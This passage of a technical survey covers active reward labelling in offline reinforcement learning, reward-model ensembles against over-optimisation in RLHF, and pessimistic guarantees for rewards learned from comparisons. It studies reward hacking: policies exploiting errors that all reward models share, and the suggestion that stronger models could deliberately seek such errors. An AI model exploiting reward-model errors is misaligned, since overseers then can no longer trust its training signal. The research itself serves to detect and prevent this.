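3. For every unlabelled transition, average the inner product of its successor features with the features of each target. Set negative results to zero and rescale the rest to sum to 1. This gives a reachability distribution H.
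4. Mix it with the distribution of the unlabelled recordings, d_beh, to get ρ = 0.1·d_beh + 0.9·H.
5. Ask for scores for the transitions with the highest ρ·σ²/(1 + σ²).

The score in step 5 takes less computation than the exact gain it replaces, but the saving is small. For n candidates with d features, Zhang and colleagues give d³ + nd² operations for the exact gain and nd² for SURE. With 49,500 candidates and 10 features, the extra d³ adds 0.02%. The exact gain also needs a second matrix product for each candidate, but this takes little computation compared with retraining the policy after every batch.

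The substitute also distributes labels differently from the exact gain. Suppose a good policy makes one type of movement 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, each type has its own feature, and the log has equally many recordings of both. If ρ matches the policy, the exact gain eventually gives the first type three times as many labels as the second, while SURE gives it nine times as many. After B labels, Φ is about 1.6/B with the exact gain and 2/B with either SURE or an equal split. SURE's advantage over a random choice should therefore come mostly from skipping movements that good policies never make.

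### Tests in linear MDPs

Zhang and colleagues first built small linear MDPs with eight known features and 4,096 recorded transitions. Each method began with the same four random labels. The table shows how many labels each method needed to reach a given share of the return achieved with full labels, averaged over 30 runs.

| States | Share of full return | SURE | Exact gain | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
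| 32 | 90% | 12 | 12 | 20 |
| 32 | 95% | 12 | 12 | 36 |
| 48 | 90% | 12 | 12 | 68 |
| 48 | 95% | 12 | 12 | 132 |

A linear reward with eight features has eight unknown numbers, so we can learn much about it from a dozen well-chosen scores. Choosing recordings to label uniformly at random wastes many labels because the policy that produced the recordings explored little.

The figures are less precise than they look. Each is 4 plus a power of two, which suggests that the researchers measured the return only at those budgets. If so, uniform choice in the larger MDP may have reached 95% anywhere between 69 and 132 labels, and small differences between SURE and the exact gain would not show up.

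### Tests in mazes and on a running robot

The larger tests use D4RL recordings of a point moving through two mazes and of a simulated two-legged runner called HalfCheetah. The true features are unknown here, so the method relies on learned ones. The table gives the percentage of states that each rule needed labelled to reach 95% of the return from full labels, averaged over 50 runs.

| Rule | Medium maze | Large maze | HalfCheetah |
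|---|---|---|---|
| SURE | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| Information-directed | 0.32 | 0.64 | 6.18 |
| Reachability only | 1.46 | 2.51 | 4.10 |
| Uncertainty only | 1.96 | 2.79 | 2.49 |
| Guided | 1.74 | 3.28 | 6.64 |
| Uniform | 2.25 | 2.88 | 7.06 |

SURE needed the fewest labels in all three, and also in a continuous version of the two-room environment, where it needed labels for 3.17% of transitions. The percentages are small partly because the datasets are large. In the medium maze, SURE needed labels for 0.20% of two million transitions, or about 4,000 labels, compared with 45,000 for uniform choice. On HalfCheetah, SURE needed about 1,400 labels and uniform choice about 14,000.

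On HalfCheetah, choosing labels carefully helped only with the last part of the return. To reach 80% of the full return, SURE needed labels for 0.30% of the data and uniform choice needed 0.36%. SURE also needed 0.36% when it began with 400 random labels instead of 64.

The two rows that use a single factor show that SURE needs both. Reachability alone did better than uncertainty alone in the mazes, where most places are irrelevant to reaching the goal, but worse on HalfCheetah. Zhang and colleagues also mapped the benefit of additional labels across a maze. The most useful new labels lay along the route to the goal when the existing labels were spread widely, and in unexplored parts when the existing labels were clustered in one area. Reachability identified the useful areas in the first case and uncertainty in the second, while SURE's score matched them in both.

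Guided sampling did about as well as uniform choice, probably because it looks only one step back from the best state. The information-directed rule came second in both mazes. It adapts an earlier online method that chooses the labels most likely to show which of several good policies has the highest return. In one respect this is closer to the real goal than the SURE bound, which also counts uncertainty that can't change which policy is best. For example, if every good policy starts with the same grip, the bound still counts uncertainty about that grip's reward. But the information-directed rule needs reliable estimates of each policy's return, and Zhang and colleagues blame poor estimates for its weak result on HalfCheetah.

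All these results use IQL. With two other offline algorithms, SURE again needed far fewer labels than uniform choice to reach 90% of the full return:

| Algorithm | Environment | SURE | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | Medium maze | 0.16% | 2.00% |
| CQL | HalfCheetah | 0.55% | 2.44% |
| TD3+BC | Medium maze | 0.14% | 1.92% |
| TD3+BC | HalfCheetah | 0.52% | 2.36% |

CQL roughly meets the theory's requirement for a pessimistic learner, while TD3+BC only keeps the policy close to the recorded actions. The comparison is only with uniform choice, so it doesn't show whether SURE still beats the information-directed rule with these algorithms.

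SURE retrains the policy after every 64 labels. In the large maze, this took about 20 times as much computing as uniform choice, but SURE needed only about one-thirtieth as many labels at the 90% level. The extra computing is worthwhile if a person has to provide each score, but not if scores are easy to obtain.

### When the current values are wrong

SURE looks for movements that lead to places it already estimates to be valuable, and early in the process those estimates may be wrong. The penalty makes this worse because a place without labels looks worthless and can't easily become a target, even though it may be one of the places most worth checking. With α = 5.3, as in the example of the two grips, a movement with its own feature needs about 30 perfect scores before its penalised reward rises above zero.

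The mixing in step 4 is meant to prevent this, but it can be too weak. Suppose the robot earns 0.8 at the left belt and 0.5 at the right one, but all the scores so far come from the right belt. The targets are then all at the right belt, and without the mixing, recordings at the left belt would have no weight. The mixing gives them some, but if 5,000 of the 49,500 unlabelled recordings lead to the right belt equally well, each of those has about 90 times as much. With separate features, SURE would collect about 180 scores for each type of movement leading to the right belt before collecting one at the left. If there were three such types, the budget of 500 scores would run out first.

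The random labels at the start make this failure less likely, unless the better option is rare in the log. None of the larger tests includes a second-best goal that could mislead the method in this way. The mazes have a single goal, and their recordings come from a planner that moved the point to many places.

Zhang and colleagues analyse the mixing with a coverage number κ. It is the inverse of the C† used for PDS, computed for the reference distribution, except that it can't fall below 1. A lower κ therefore means better coverage. If a learner always picks the label with the highest exact gain for a fixed reference distribution, they prove

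suboptimality ≤ Γ_off + (2α/(1 − γ)) · √( 2κr/B )

where r is the number of independent directions in feature space that the reference distribution covers. Four times as many labels would halve the second term, apart from the slow growth of α.

SURE itself has no such guarantee, since its reference distribution changes in every round and it doesn't use the exact gain. In the analysis, if the reachability distribution matches the optimal policy, κ for the mixture is at most 1/0.9, or about 1.1. If it is completely wrong, κ can be up to ten times its value for the recordings alone, which makes the second term about 3.2 times larger. In the worst case, the proven bound is better for a learner that ignores the value estimates and uses the distribution of the recordings, so the argument for reachability depends on the experiments.

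The proof also does not account for a learner running out of useful recordings. Suppose there are two types of movement with separate features, and the reference distribution gives half its weight to a type that appears only once in the log. Once that recording is scored, σ² for its type stays at 1/2, so Φ cannot fall below 0.25, but the theorem implies that Φ is below 0.25 after 17 labels. The rate therefore holds only if the log has enough similar recordings to score, or if people can score the same noisy movement repeatedly.

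The recordings must also cover every direction in feature space that the optimal policy uses, or κ is infinite. This is still easier to satisfy than the condition in PDS, which required the labelled data alone to cover the optimal policy. The learner can request a score for the suction cup if it appears unscored in the recordings, but no choice of labels will help if it never appears there.

People often give feedback by comparing two options instead of scoring one. Choosing what to label then means choosing which pairs to compare. In *Active Reward Modeling*, a study of this choice for language models, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) argue that a good set of comparisons should cover a wide range of possible answers and pair answers whose rewards differ moderately. If one answer is far better than the other, the result is almost certain in advance, so the comparison adds little information.

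## Ensembles of reward models in language model training (from 2023)

Developers of language models have the parcel robot's problem too, because people can judge only a small part of the answers that need a reward. They fit a reward model to human comparisons and train the language model to raise the predicted reward, so training also favours answers that the reward model overestimates. Unlike the robot's dynamics, a language model's dynamics are known exactly, because the next state is just the text so far plus one more word. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that only the reward is uncertain. In 2023, researchers began to test whether ensembles, which PDS uses in control tasks, could also prevent over-optimisation in language models.

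### From comparisons to a trained policy

Each comparison consists of a prompt x and two answers, one of which a person preferred. The standard model, named after Bradley and Terry, turns a difference in reward into a probability:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp( r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁) ))

If y₁ has a reward of 1 and y₂ a reward of 0, y₁ is chosen 73% of the time. Training adjusts the function r to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

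The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers to a prompt and the user receives the one with the highest predicted reward. This has the same selection effect as the choice between the two grips.

The other way is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which changes the language model itself so that it writes high-reward answers more often. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes many small updates. Most versions also penalise the model for moving away from its starting point:

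training reward = r(x, y) − η · log( π(y | x) / π_init(y | x) )

The average of the logarithm over the trained model π's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from the initial model π_init. It is zero if the two models are identical. If the initial model gives an answer 1% of the time and the trained model always gives it, the divergence is log 100, or 4.6. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 for 16 answers and 5.9 for 1,000.

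The KL penalty limits distribution shift without accounting for how reliable the reward model is for a given answer. An ensemble penalty accounts for this reliability, at least when the members disagree about unreliable predictions.

### The gold-reward experiments of 2022

Measuring over-optimisation with human judges takes very many comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labelled the preferred answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these pairs and optimised a language model of 1.2 billion parameters against the proxies. The gold model then scored the resulting answers.

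As optimisation went on, the proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold reward well:

- best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects the early gain and β the later damage. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the gold reward peaks at 1.25 when the divergence is 6.25, or about 1,400 answers per prompt. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results with up to 1,000 answers and then confirmed it with 60,000.

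Larger proxies and more comparisons led to higher gold rewards, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the number of comparisons, which developers have to pay people to make. The KL penalty acted like early stopping. It ended training at a lower divergence but didn't raise the gold reward reached at any given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

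Gao and colleagues distinguish several causes of the gap between true and proxy reward. One is the selection effect. If the true reward and the proxy's error are independent and normal with equal variance, an answer whose predicted reward is 2 above average has an expected true reward only 1 above average. This slows the rise in true reward but can't reverse it. They attribute the fall in true reward mainly to distribution shift. If longer answers are always better in the training data, for example, the proxy may learn that length is good without limit, and optimisation then produces answers so long that the rule no longer holds. Averaging several reward models reduces independent errors, but every member of an ensemble can learn the same rule about length.

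### Three ways to combine the members

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, train k reward models R₁, …, R_k and compare three ways to combine them:

- the mean, R̄ = (1/k) Σ Rᵢ;
- the worst case, minᵢ Rᵢ;
- the mean minus a multiple of the variance, R̄ − λ · (1/k) Σ (Rᵢ − R̄)².

Suppose five members score two answers, and λ = 0.5.

| | Members' predictions | True reward | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalised |
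|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Answer 2 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

One member overestimates answer 1 so much that the mean ranks it first. The other two rules choose answer 2. Taking the worst case protects against overestimation whenever at least one member doesn't overestimate the answer.

PDS subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation rather than the variance. Doubling every prediction doubles the mean and the standard deviation but quadruples the variance, so with a variance penalty, λ has to change with the scale of the rewards.

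Another complication is that comparisons determine only differences in reward. An ensemble member could add 10 to its predictions for every answer to one prompt and fit the comparisons equally well, but its predictions would then never be the ensemble's minimum. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) prevent this in *Helping or Herding?* by adding a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair towards zero.

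Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules from one formula:

r̃ = −η · log( (1/k) Σ exp(−Rᵢ/η) )

A very large KL penalty weight η gives the mean of the predictions, and a very small one gives the worst case. If the predictions follow a normal distribution, the result is the mean minus 1/(2η) times the variance. This suggests setting the variance's weight λ to 1/(2η), so that developers wouldn't have to tune λ separately.

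That default can be far too severe. With η = 0.1, the full formula gives answer 1 a reward of 0.37, but the variance version gives −2.84, far below the lowest of the five predictions. Coste and colleagues used a KL weight of 0.01 in their main PPO runs. The default would then be λ = 50, but the values they used included 0.1 and 0.5. Hahami and colleagues allow the two coefficients to differ and warn that the variance version can be too pessimistic when η is small.

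The variance estimate is also uncertain in a small ensemble. For normally distributed predictions from k members, its relative standard error is √(2/(k − 1)), which is 71% for five members. Reducing this to 20% would take 51 members.

### Results with five members

Coste and colleagues repeated the gold-reward design with public models. The language model had 1.4 billion parameters, the gold model had 7 billion, and the proxy reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. Each standard ensemble had five members trained on the same comparisons for 46,000 prompts. The members differed only in the random starting weights of their last layer and in the order of the data. Because human annotators often disagree, the researchers also trained ensembles on comparisons in which 25% of the labels were wrong.

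Best-of-n sampling used up to 12,500 answers per prompt, which corresponds to a divergence of 8.4. With the 44-million-parameter reward models, ensembles raised the final gold reward over that of the average single member by up to about 30% when the labels were clean and up to about 75% when they were noisy. The gold reward did not fall under the worst-case rule or the variance penalty, and it fell under the mean only when the labels were noisy.

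Over-optimisation was harder to prevent with PPO than with best-of-n sampling. Without a KL penalty, the worst-case rule and the variance penalty reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with η = 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss in performance. A single reward model needed η = 0.2, which reduced performance considerably. Best-of-n sampling can only pick from answers that the initial model writes, while PPO can move the model far from them. The small KL penalty probably helps by keeping the model out of regions where all five reward models are wrong.

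With noisy labels, the variance among the reward models grew about 2.5-fold during PPO training on their mean, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty. This supports the idea behind the penalty, that training on the mean leads the language model towards answers on which the reward models disagree.

Ensembles of four did about as well as ensembles of five, and both did noticeably better than ensembles of three. Ensembles also helped with the 1.3-billion-parameter reward models, which are nearly as large as the language model. These gains were in addition to those from more training data.

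The artificial label noise suits ensembles better than real disagreement might. If 25% of labels are flipped at random, the answer that the gold model scores higher still wins 75% of its comparisons, so the ranking will be right with enough data. An annotator who always prefers longer answers makes a consistent error, and more data would only reinforce it in every ensemble member. For the main PPO comparison, the researchers also chose each method's KL weight using the final gold reward, which isn't available in real training. However, the results depended little on λ within a reasonable range.

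### Different pretraining or only different fine-tuning

A reward model usually starts as a language model pretrained on a large body of general text, and is then fine-tuned on comparisons. All five ensemble members in the experiments by Coste and colleagues started from the same pretrained model, so they could easily have inherited the same errors.

Eisenstein and colleagues tested this by pretraining five models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The random seed determined each model's starting weights and sample of text. They then fine-tuned each model five times on each task, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. The tasks were summarising online posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries consistent with their source. People provided the comparisons for the first two tasks.

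The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. At the largest size, their accuracy on summaries of posts averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But two models with different pretraining gave their highest scores to different answers out of 16 more than half the time. A model was also more likely to score another model's top answer too highly if the two shared their pretraining.

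The table shows how often a larger reward model preferred the summary selected by best-of-n sampling to one from the initial language model.

| Reward used for selection | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single model | 85.3% |
| Mean of five, different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Mean of five, different pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

Varying the pretraining seed more than doubled the gain from using an ensemble, from 2.0 to 4.7 points. How the members were combined mattered less. Taking the mean usually gave the best or nearly the best results, and taking the worst case generally did worse, although more cautious rules did slightly better with the smaller models on summaries. Hahami and colleagues point out that the worst case uses only the lowest prediction, which could explain why it does badly when the ensemble is small or its members are closely correlated.

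During reinforcement learning, the larger reward model's score sometimes fell even though the training objective rose. This happened most with single models and least with ensembles that varied in pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues reach a less favourable conclusion about ensembles than Coste and colleagues, who found that a small KL penalty was enough to stop the fall. The two studies differ in several ways, including the source of the comparisons and the length of training, so the seeds alone don't explain the difference in their conclusions.

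### When every member makes the same error

Eisenstein and colleagues found five changes in behaviour that even the pretraining ensembles didn't prevent. The assistant began to write about half its answers as lists, although only about 8% of answers in the comparison data were lists. Summaries of posts became twice as long and copied about twice as much from the source. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary that claims less contains fewer errors.

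Suppose a list that doesn't answer the question has a true reward of 0.1, and all five members predict 0.9. The mean is 0.9, the worst case is 0.9 and the variance is zero. The penalised reward is then

0.9 − λ · 0 = 0.9

for every λ. Answer 2 in the earlier table, with a true reward of 0.7, gets between 0.60 and 0.68, so all three rules choose the list and lose 0.6. Increasing λ makes matters worse, because it lowers the reward of answer 2, on which the members differ slightly, and leaves that of the list unchanged.

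Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensemble members disagree mostly about answers near the boundary between good and bad. Optimisation can move the language model far from that boundary, to a region where all the members extrapolate in the same direction, so a larger distribution shift doesn't produce a larger penalty.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no analysis of an ensemble's predictions alone can detect an error that all its members share. For example, five predictions of 0.9 fit a true reward of 0.9 with no error just as well as a true reward of 0.1 with a shared error of 0.8. Only outside evidence, such as a new human judgement, can distinguish the two cases.

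They also calculate what happens when errors are partly shared. If each of J members has error variance σ² and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, then

variance of the mean's error = σ² · (1 + (J − 1)ρ) / J

expected variance among the members = σ² · (J − 1)(1 − ρ) / J

The second formula assumes that the members have no separate offsets for a prompt. The table shows the results of both formulas for five members with σ² = 1. Its last column uses the selection effect that Gao and colleagues describe, for a true reward that also has variance 1.

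| Correlation of errors | Error variance of the mean | Variance among members | Share of the predicted gain that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 83% |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 63% |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 52% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 50% |

As the reward models' errors become more correlated, the mean of their predictions becomes less accurate. The models also disagree less, so the errors are harder to detect from their disagreement. With a correlation of 1, the ensemble is no better than a single model.

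In one of their tests, averaging four reward models gave about the same error variance as averaging 1.5 independent ones. The formula then gives a correlation of about 0.56 between the models' errors, so averaging even an unlimited number of similar models would reduce the variance only as much as averaging about 1.8 independent ones.

In another test, Afrin and Shihab used five reward models to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, where a program can check whether the answer is right. On average, using all five together led to a correct choice 2.8 percentage points more often than using a single model, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. Choosing by the mean score gave a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, and choosing by the worst case or with the uncertainty penalty gave one for 10.8%. That difference is well within the margin of error. The language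 model got only 3% of its answers right, so the test provides little evidence about choosing among mostly good answers.

### Cheaper ensembles

An ensemble of five full reward models needs about five times the memory and computing of one. Pretraining each member separately costs far more. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, use one shared network, called an encoder, that turns the prompt and answer into a list of features. Several linear "heads" each compute a reward from these features, and the lowest one is the training reward:

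r̃(x, y) = minᵢ wᵢᵀφ(x, y)

If the encoder produces 2,048 features, an extra head adds about 2,000 parameters, compared with more than a billion for another full model of the size they used.

The experiments compared a reward model with three heads on a shared encoder to an ensemble of three full reward models and to a single reward model. The policy and the reward models had 1.3 billion parameters, and the gold model had 6.7 billion. Under PPO, the gold reward rose and then fell with the single reward model. The multi-head model largely avoided this, and its gold reward, averaged over three training runs, was similar to that of the full ensemble. It needed only one pass through the comparisons, while each full model had three. Because it also has one encoder instead of three, training it takes roughly one ninth of the compute.

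The comparison may understate how well a full ensemble can perform. Ahmed and colleagues used three members, saying that earlier work found no gain from four or five. But Coste and colleagues found a noticeable gain when they went from three members to four. The result shows that three heads can match three models, but not that they can match the best full ensemble.

Shared features also limit how much the heads can disagree. If the encoder can't distinguish a useful list from an empty one, no head can. If the encoder were frozen and the heads were trained to convergence with regularisation, they would all reach the same solution, like the identical ridge regressions in the discussion of PDS. Ahmed and colleagues train the encoder together with the heads, and the heads stay different because they start from different weights.

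Developers can also give each member its own low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small sets of extra weights inside a shared network. These can change the features as well as the final reward. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of adapters were more effective against over-optimisation than linear heads. Another option is to average the weights of several reward models into a single model. Each prediction then takes only as much compute as one model needs, but there are no longer separate predictions whose disagreement can be penalised.

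Some methods don't use an ensemble. A Bayesian last layer calculates the uncertainty of a single linear head from the features in its training data, much as the linear version of PDS does. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises answers whose features lie far from those of the initial language model's answers. This penalty can be large even when five reward models would all predict 0.9. It works only if the features capture what is unusual about the answer, and it also penalises good answers that are unfamiliar.

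### Cost, calibration and newer tests

Recent studies don't establish whether, in general, a developer should use several reward models or one larger one. Coste and colleagues show that ensembles and larger models help independently, but this doesn't determine how to divide a fixed budget between them.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) compares the costs of using language models to grade answers against a written list of criteria. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, provided the training reward, and the method discarded answers on which they disagreed too much. The resulting policy scored higher on HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions, than one trained with GPT-4o as the only judge. The two judges cost $4.46 in total, and GPT-4o cost $18.42. Calling the two judges one after the other took about twice as long per batch as calling GPT-4o-mini alone.

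Training with GPT-4o-mini as the only judge gave a reported score of 33.9, compared with 33.5 for GPT-4o. If both scores come from the same evaluation, the more expensive judge brought no benefit even before the second cheap judge was added, so it may have been easy to beat.

An ensemble's spread must also be calibrated to work as a penalty, meaning that it matches the size of the errors. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares the calibration of ensembles and Bayesian methods. Each method gives a range for the probability that one answer beats another. If the range starts at 70% but the answer wins only 60% of such comparisons, the lower limit is 10 points too high. The model's size and starting point mattered more than other design choices, and most earlier studies could have done better by starting from a model already tuned to predict rewards.

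These measurements use a fixed set of comparisons, so good calibration before training doesn't guarantee good calibration afterwards. The 25 reward models of Eisenstein and colleagues were almost equally accurate on such a set but diverged once optimisation had changed the answers.

Disagreement within an ensemble can also reflect disagreement between people, which more data won't remove. If 60% of people prefer one answer and 40% the other, a single model that always predicts the majority's choice has a squared error of 0.4², or 0.16, in predicting the vote share. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains ensembles to match such vote shares, and two to four weak reward models do better than any single deterministic model can. The spread in such an ensemble represents differences between people, so subtracting it from the reward would penalise answers for being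 controversial.

Hahami and colleagues identify a related problem in ordinary comparison data. A label that records only the winner is the same whether the annotator was 51% or 99% sure. They recommend recording the annotator's confidence and training with a scoring rule that uses it.

Developers can also correct shared errors by collecting new comparisons during training. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of collecting comparisons of the latest model's answers, retraining the reward model and optimising the language model again. A gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled the comparisons. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round, and training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked much better than the other ways of managing the data. They also tried combining the reward models from successive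 rounds by taking the mean score, taking the lowest score or averaging the models' weights. A small amount of over-optimisation remained after four rounds in every design.

For most methods, the gains diminished after the third round. This roughly fits a prediction by Gao and colleagues that splitting a fixed total distance d into k rounds adds βd·log k to the gold reward. Going from one round to two adds 0.69βd, while going from three to four adds only 0.29βd. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same across rounds, which may not be true in practice.

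### Stronger language models

It isn't clear how well ensembles work against more capable language models. Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL divergence. But they tested only those two sizes, and expected that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. A model able to do so could look for errors that all the ensemble members share.

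Afrin and Shihab prove that if the errors have normal-like tails and v bounds the variance of the mean's error, the highest-scoring of K answers is on average at most 2√(2v·log K) worse than the best of them. Going from 32 answers to 1,024 raises this limit by only about 40%. However, the guarantee fails if the language model learns to produce answers with larger errors, since v then grows during training. They tested only small language models and leave open whether their results extend to the most advanced ones.

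*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more cautious offline training, which kept the policy closer to its starting point, led to more over-optimisation when training continued online. The study used models trained to reason step by step and an ensemble of three reward models with 1.7 billion parameters each. The caution came from a penalty on moving away from the initial policy, not a penalty on disagreement within the ensemble, so the finding isn't direct evidence against reward ensembles. It does show that low divergence from the initial policy after offline training doesn't reliably indicate that later training will be safe.

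Worst-case ensembles have also spread beyond PPO. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the worst-case rule to a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

### The gold reward is also a model

Gold-reward experiments measure a proxy's error against another model rather than against what people want. Suppose the empty list has a true reward of 0.1, the proxy predicts 0.9, and the gold model, which learned from similar data, gives it 0.8. The measured error is 0.1, but the real error is 0.8. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. They add that even real human labels can miss what people intend, for instance when an answer only appears to meet the request.

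Eisenstein and colleagues found signs of this problem. They evaluated their ensembles with a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons. When they instead used PaLM 2 as the evaluator, a separate language model not trained on those comparisons, they found more cases in which further training made the answers worse. An evaluator trained on the same data as the ensembles can therefore miss some of the over-optimisation.

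The gold model can also make an ensemble look worse than it is. Afrin and Shihab show that if the gold model has independent errors with variance τ², every member appears to have an extra shared error of the same variance, while the disagreement among members doesn't change. Their estimate that four reward models are worth only 1.5 independent ones relies on a learned evaluator, so some of the apparent shared error may come from that evaluator.

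They propose measuring the errors against two gold models whose errors are independent of each other and of the members' errors. The covariance between the two sets of measurements then leaves out the gold models' noise. This worked in simulations, but independent gold models are hard to find. Two evaluators from different model families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics answers and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended slightly to rank answers in opposite orders. An experiment on such prompts could easily reach a different conclusion with a different gold model.

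Tasks with answers that a program can check avoid the problem, but most of what people ask an assistant to do is not like this. Even for checkable tasks, proving a useful limit on the error takes a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab calculated a bound from 80 pairs of mathematics answers, but it was too wide to rule anything out. They estimate that a precise bound would need about 100,000 pairs.

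## Pessimistic guarantees for rewards learned from comparisons (2023 to 2026)

Experiments with reward ensembles show that pessimism often helps, but they don't guarantee that it will help with a new set of comparisons. Since 2023, researchers have extended the guarantees of offline reinforcement learning to rewards learned from comparisons. These guarantees again require the data to cover only a good policy, but coverage is defined differently when people compare answers instead of scoring them.

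The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences in reward, so comparisons cannot determine the reward's overall level. That level doesn't matter when choosing between answers to the same prompt. PDS could cut its penalised rewards off at zero because zero was the lowest possible reward, but a reward learned from comparisons has no such minimum. A pessimistic learner therefore has to measure each answer's reward relative to another answer's.

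### A single lucky win

Suppose people have compared answers A and B 400 times, and A won 300 times. Someone also compared A with a third answer, C, once, and C won.

Maximum likelihood finds the rewards that make these results most probable. For A and B it matches the observed 75%, so their rewards differ by log 3, or 1.10. The probability of C's win keeps rising towards 1 as C's reward grows, so C's fitted reward has no upper limit. In practice, capping the rewards or stopping training early keeps it finite, but C still ranks first.

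| Answer | Wins against A | Fitted reward minus A's | Lowest plausible reward minus A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0 | 0 |
| B | 100 of 400 | −1.10 | −1.29 |
| C | 1 of 1 | unbounded | −2.94 |

The last column gives the lowest difference that the results don't rule out at the 5% level. A difference of −2.94 would mean that C beats A only 5% of the time, and a single win for C isn't enough to rule that out. A pessimistic rule ranks the answers by this column and keeps A. C would need five wins in a row to overtake A.

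More data doesn't necessarily help the plain fit. Suppose C's true chance of beating A is 25%, so choosing C loses 1.10, and each of n comparisons involves C with probability 1/n. For any n above 1, C appears exactly once in at least 37% of datasets. In a quarter of those, C wins and the plain fit chooses it. The average loss is therefore at least 0.1, however large n is.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove for one bandit with four actions that the expected loss of plain maximum likelihood is at least 0.1 for any number of comparisons n above 1, while the loss of a pessimistic version shrinks like 1/√n with high probability. They also simulated this bandit with 10 to 500 comparisons. With more comparisons, the plain fit's parameters became more accurate, but the resulting policy did not improve.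 This can happen because their measure of accuracy gives little weight to errors about actions that appear in few comparisons.

### The max-min policy

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao assume that the reward is linear in known features, r(s, a) = θᵀφ(s, a), where s is the prompt and a is the answer. For a language model, φ could be the output of the pretrained network with its last layer removed. Their pessimistic method has four steps.

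1. Find the maximum likelihood estimate θ̂, with a limit on its size.
2. For each comparison, take the difference x between the features of the two answers, and compute Σ = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ.
3. Form the confidence set of all θ with (θ − θ̂)ᵀ(Σ + λI)(θ − θ̂) ≤ f², where f is large enough for the set to contain the true θ with high probability.
4. Compute the lowest value of each policy over the confidence set, and choose the policy for which this lowest value is highest.

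The set is an ellipsoid like the one in PDS, but it uses differences between answers instead of the answers themselves. Write φ̄_π for the average features of policy π's answers over all prompts, and v for the features of a reference answer. The lowest value of π relative to the reference is

Ĵ(π) = (φ̄_π − v)ᵀθ̂ − f·√( (φ̄_π − v)ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹(φ̄_π − v) )

This rule finds the worst θ separately for each policy. Always using grip A has a worst case of about 0.43, and always using grip B has a worst case of at most zero, so the rule chooses A. The version of PDS with the faulty proof instead picks a single worst θ before it picks the policy, which can leave the two grips tied.

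The penalty is also smaller than one computed separately for each answer, because it applies to the policy's average features. With ten equally common kinds of prompt that have separate features and equal coverage, it is about a third as large. The disadvantage is that the learner has to choose its answers to all prompts together.

The guarantee follows from the same steps as for the two grips. With high probability,

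suboptimality ≤ C·√( (d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB² ) · √( (φ̄_π⋆ − v)ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹(φ̄_π⋆ − v) )

where C is a constant, d is the number of features and B limits the length of θ. If L limits the length of φ, two rewards can differ by up to 2LB, and the proof gives 1/γ = 2 + exp(2LB) + exp(−2LB). (The statement of the lemma has LB in place of 2LB.)

This factor grows very quickly with the largest possible difference between rewards. If rewards can differ by at most 2, 1/γ is about 9.5; if they can differ by 10, it is about 22,000, and the same guarantee takes about five million times as many comparisons. People almost always choose an answer that is clearly better, so their choices hardly distinguish a difference of 5 from one of 10. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao also prove that, for a fixed range of rewards, no method can in general improve on the bound by more than a constant factor.

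### Coverage of differences

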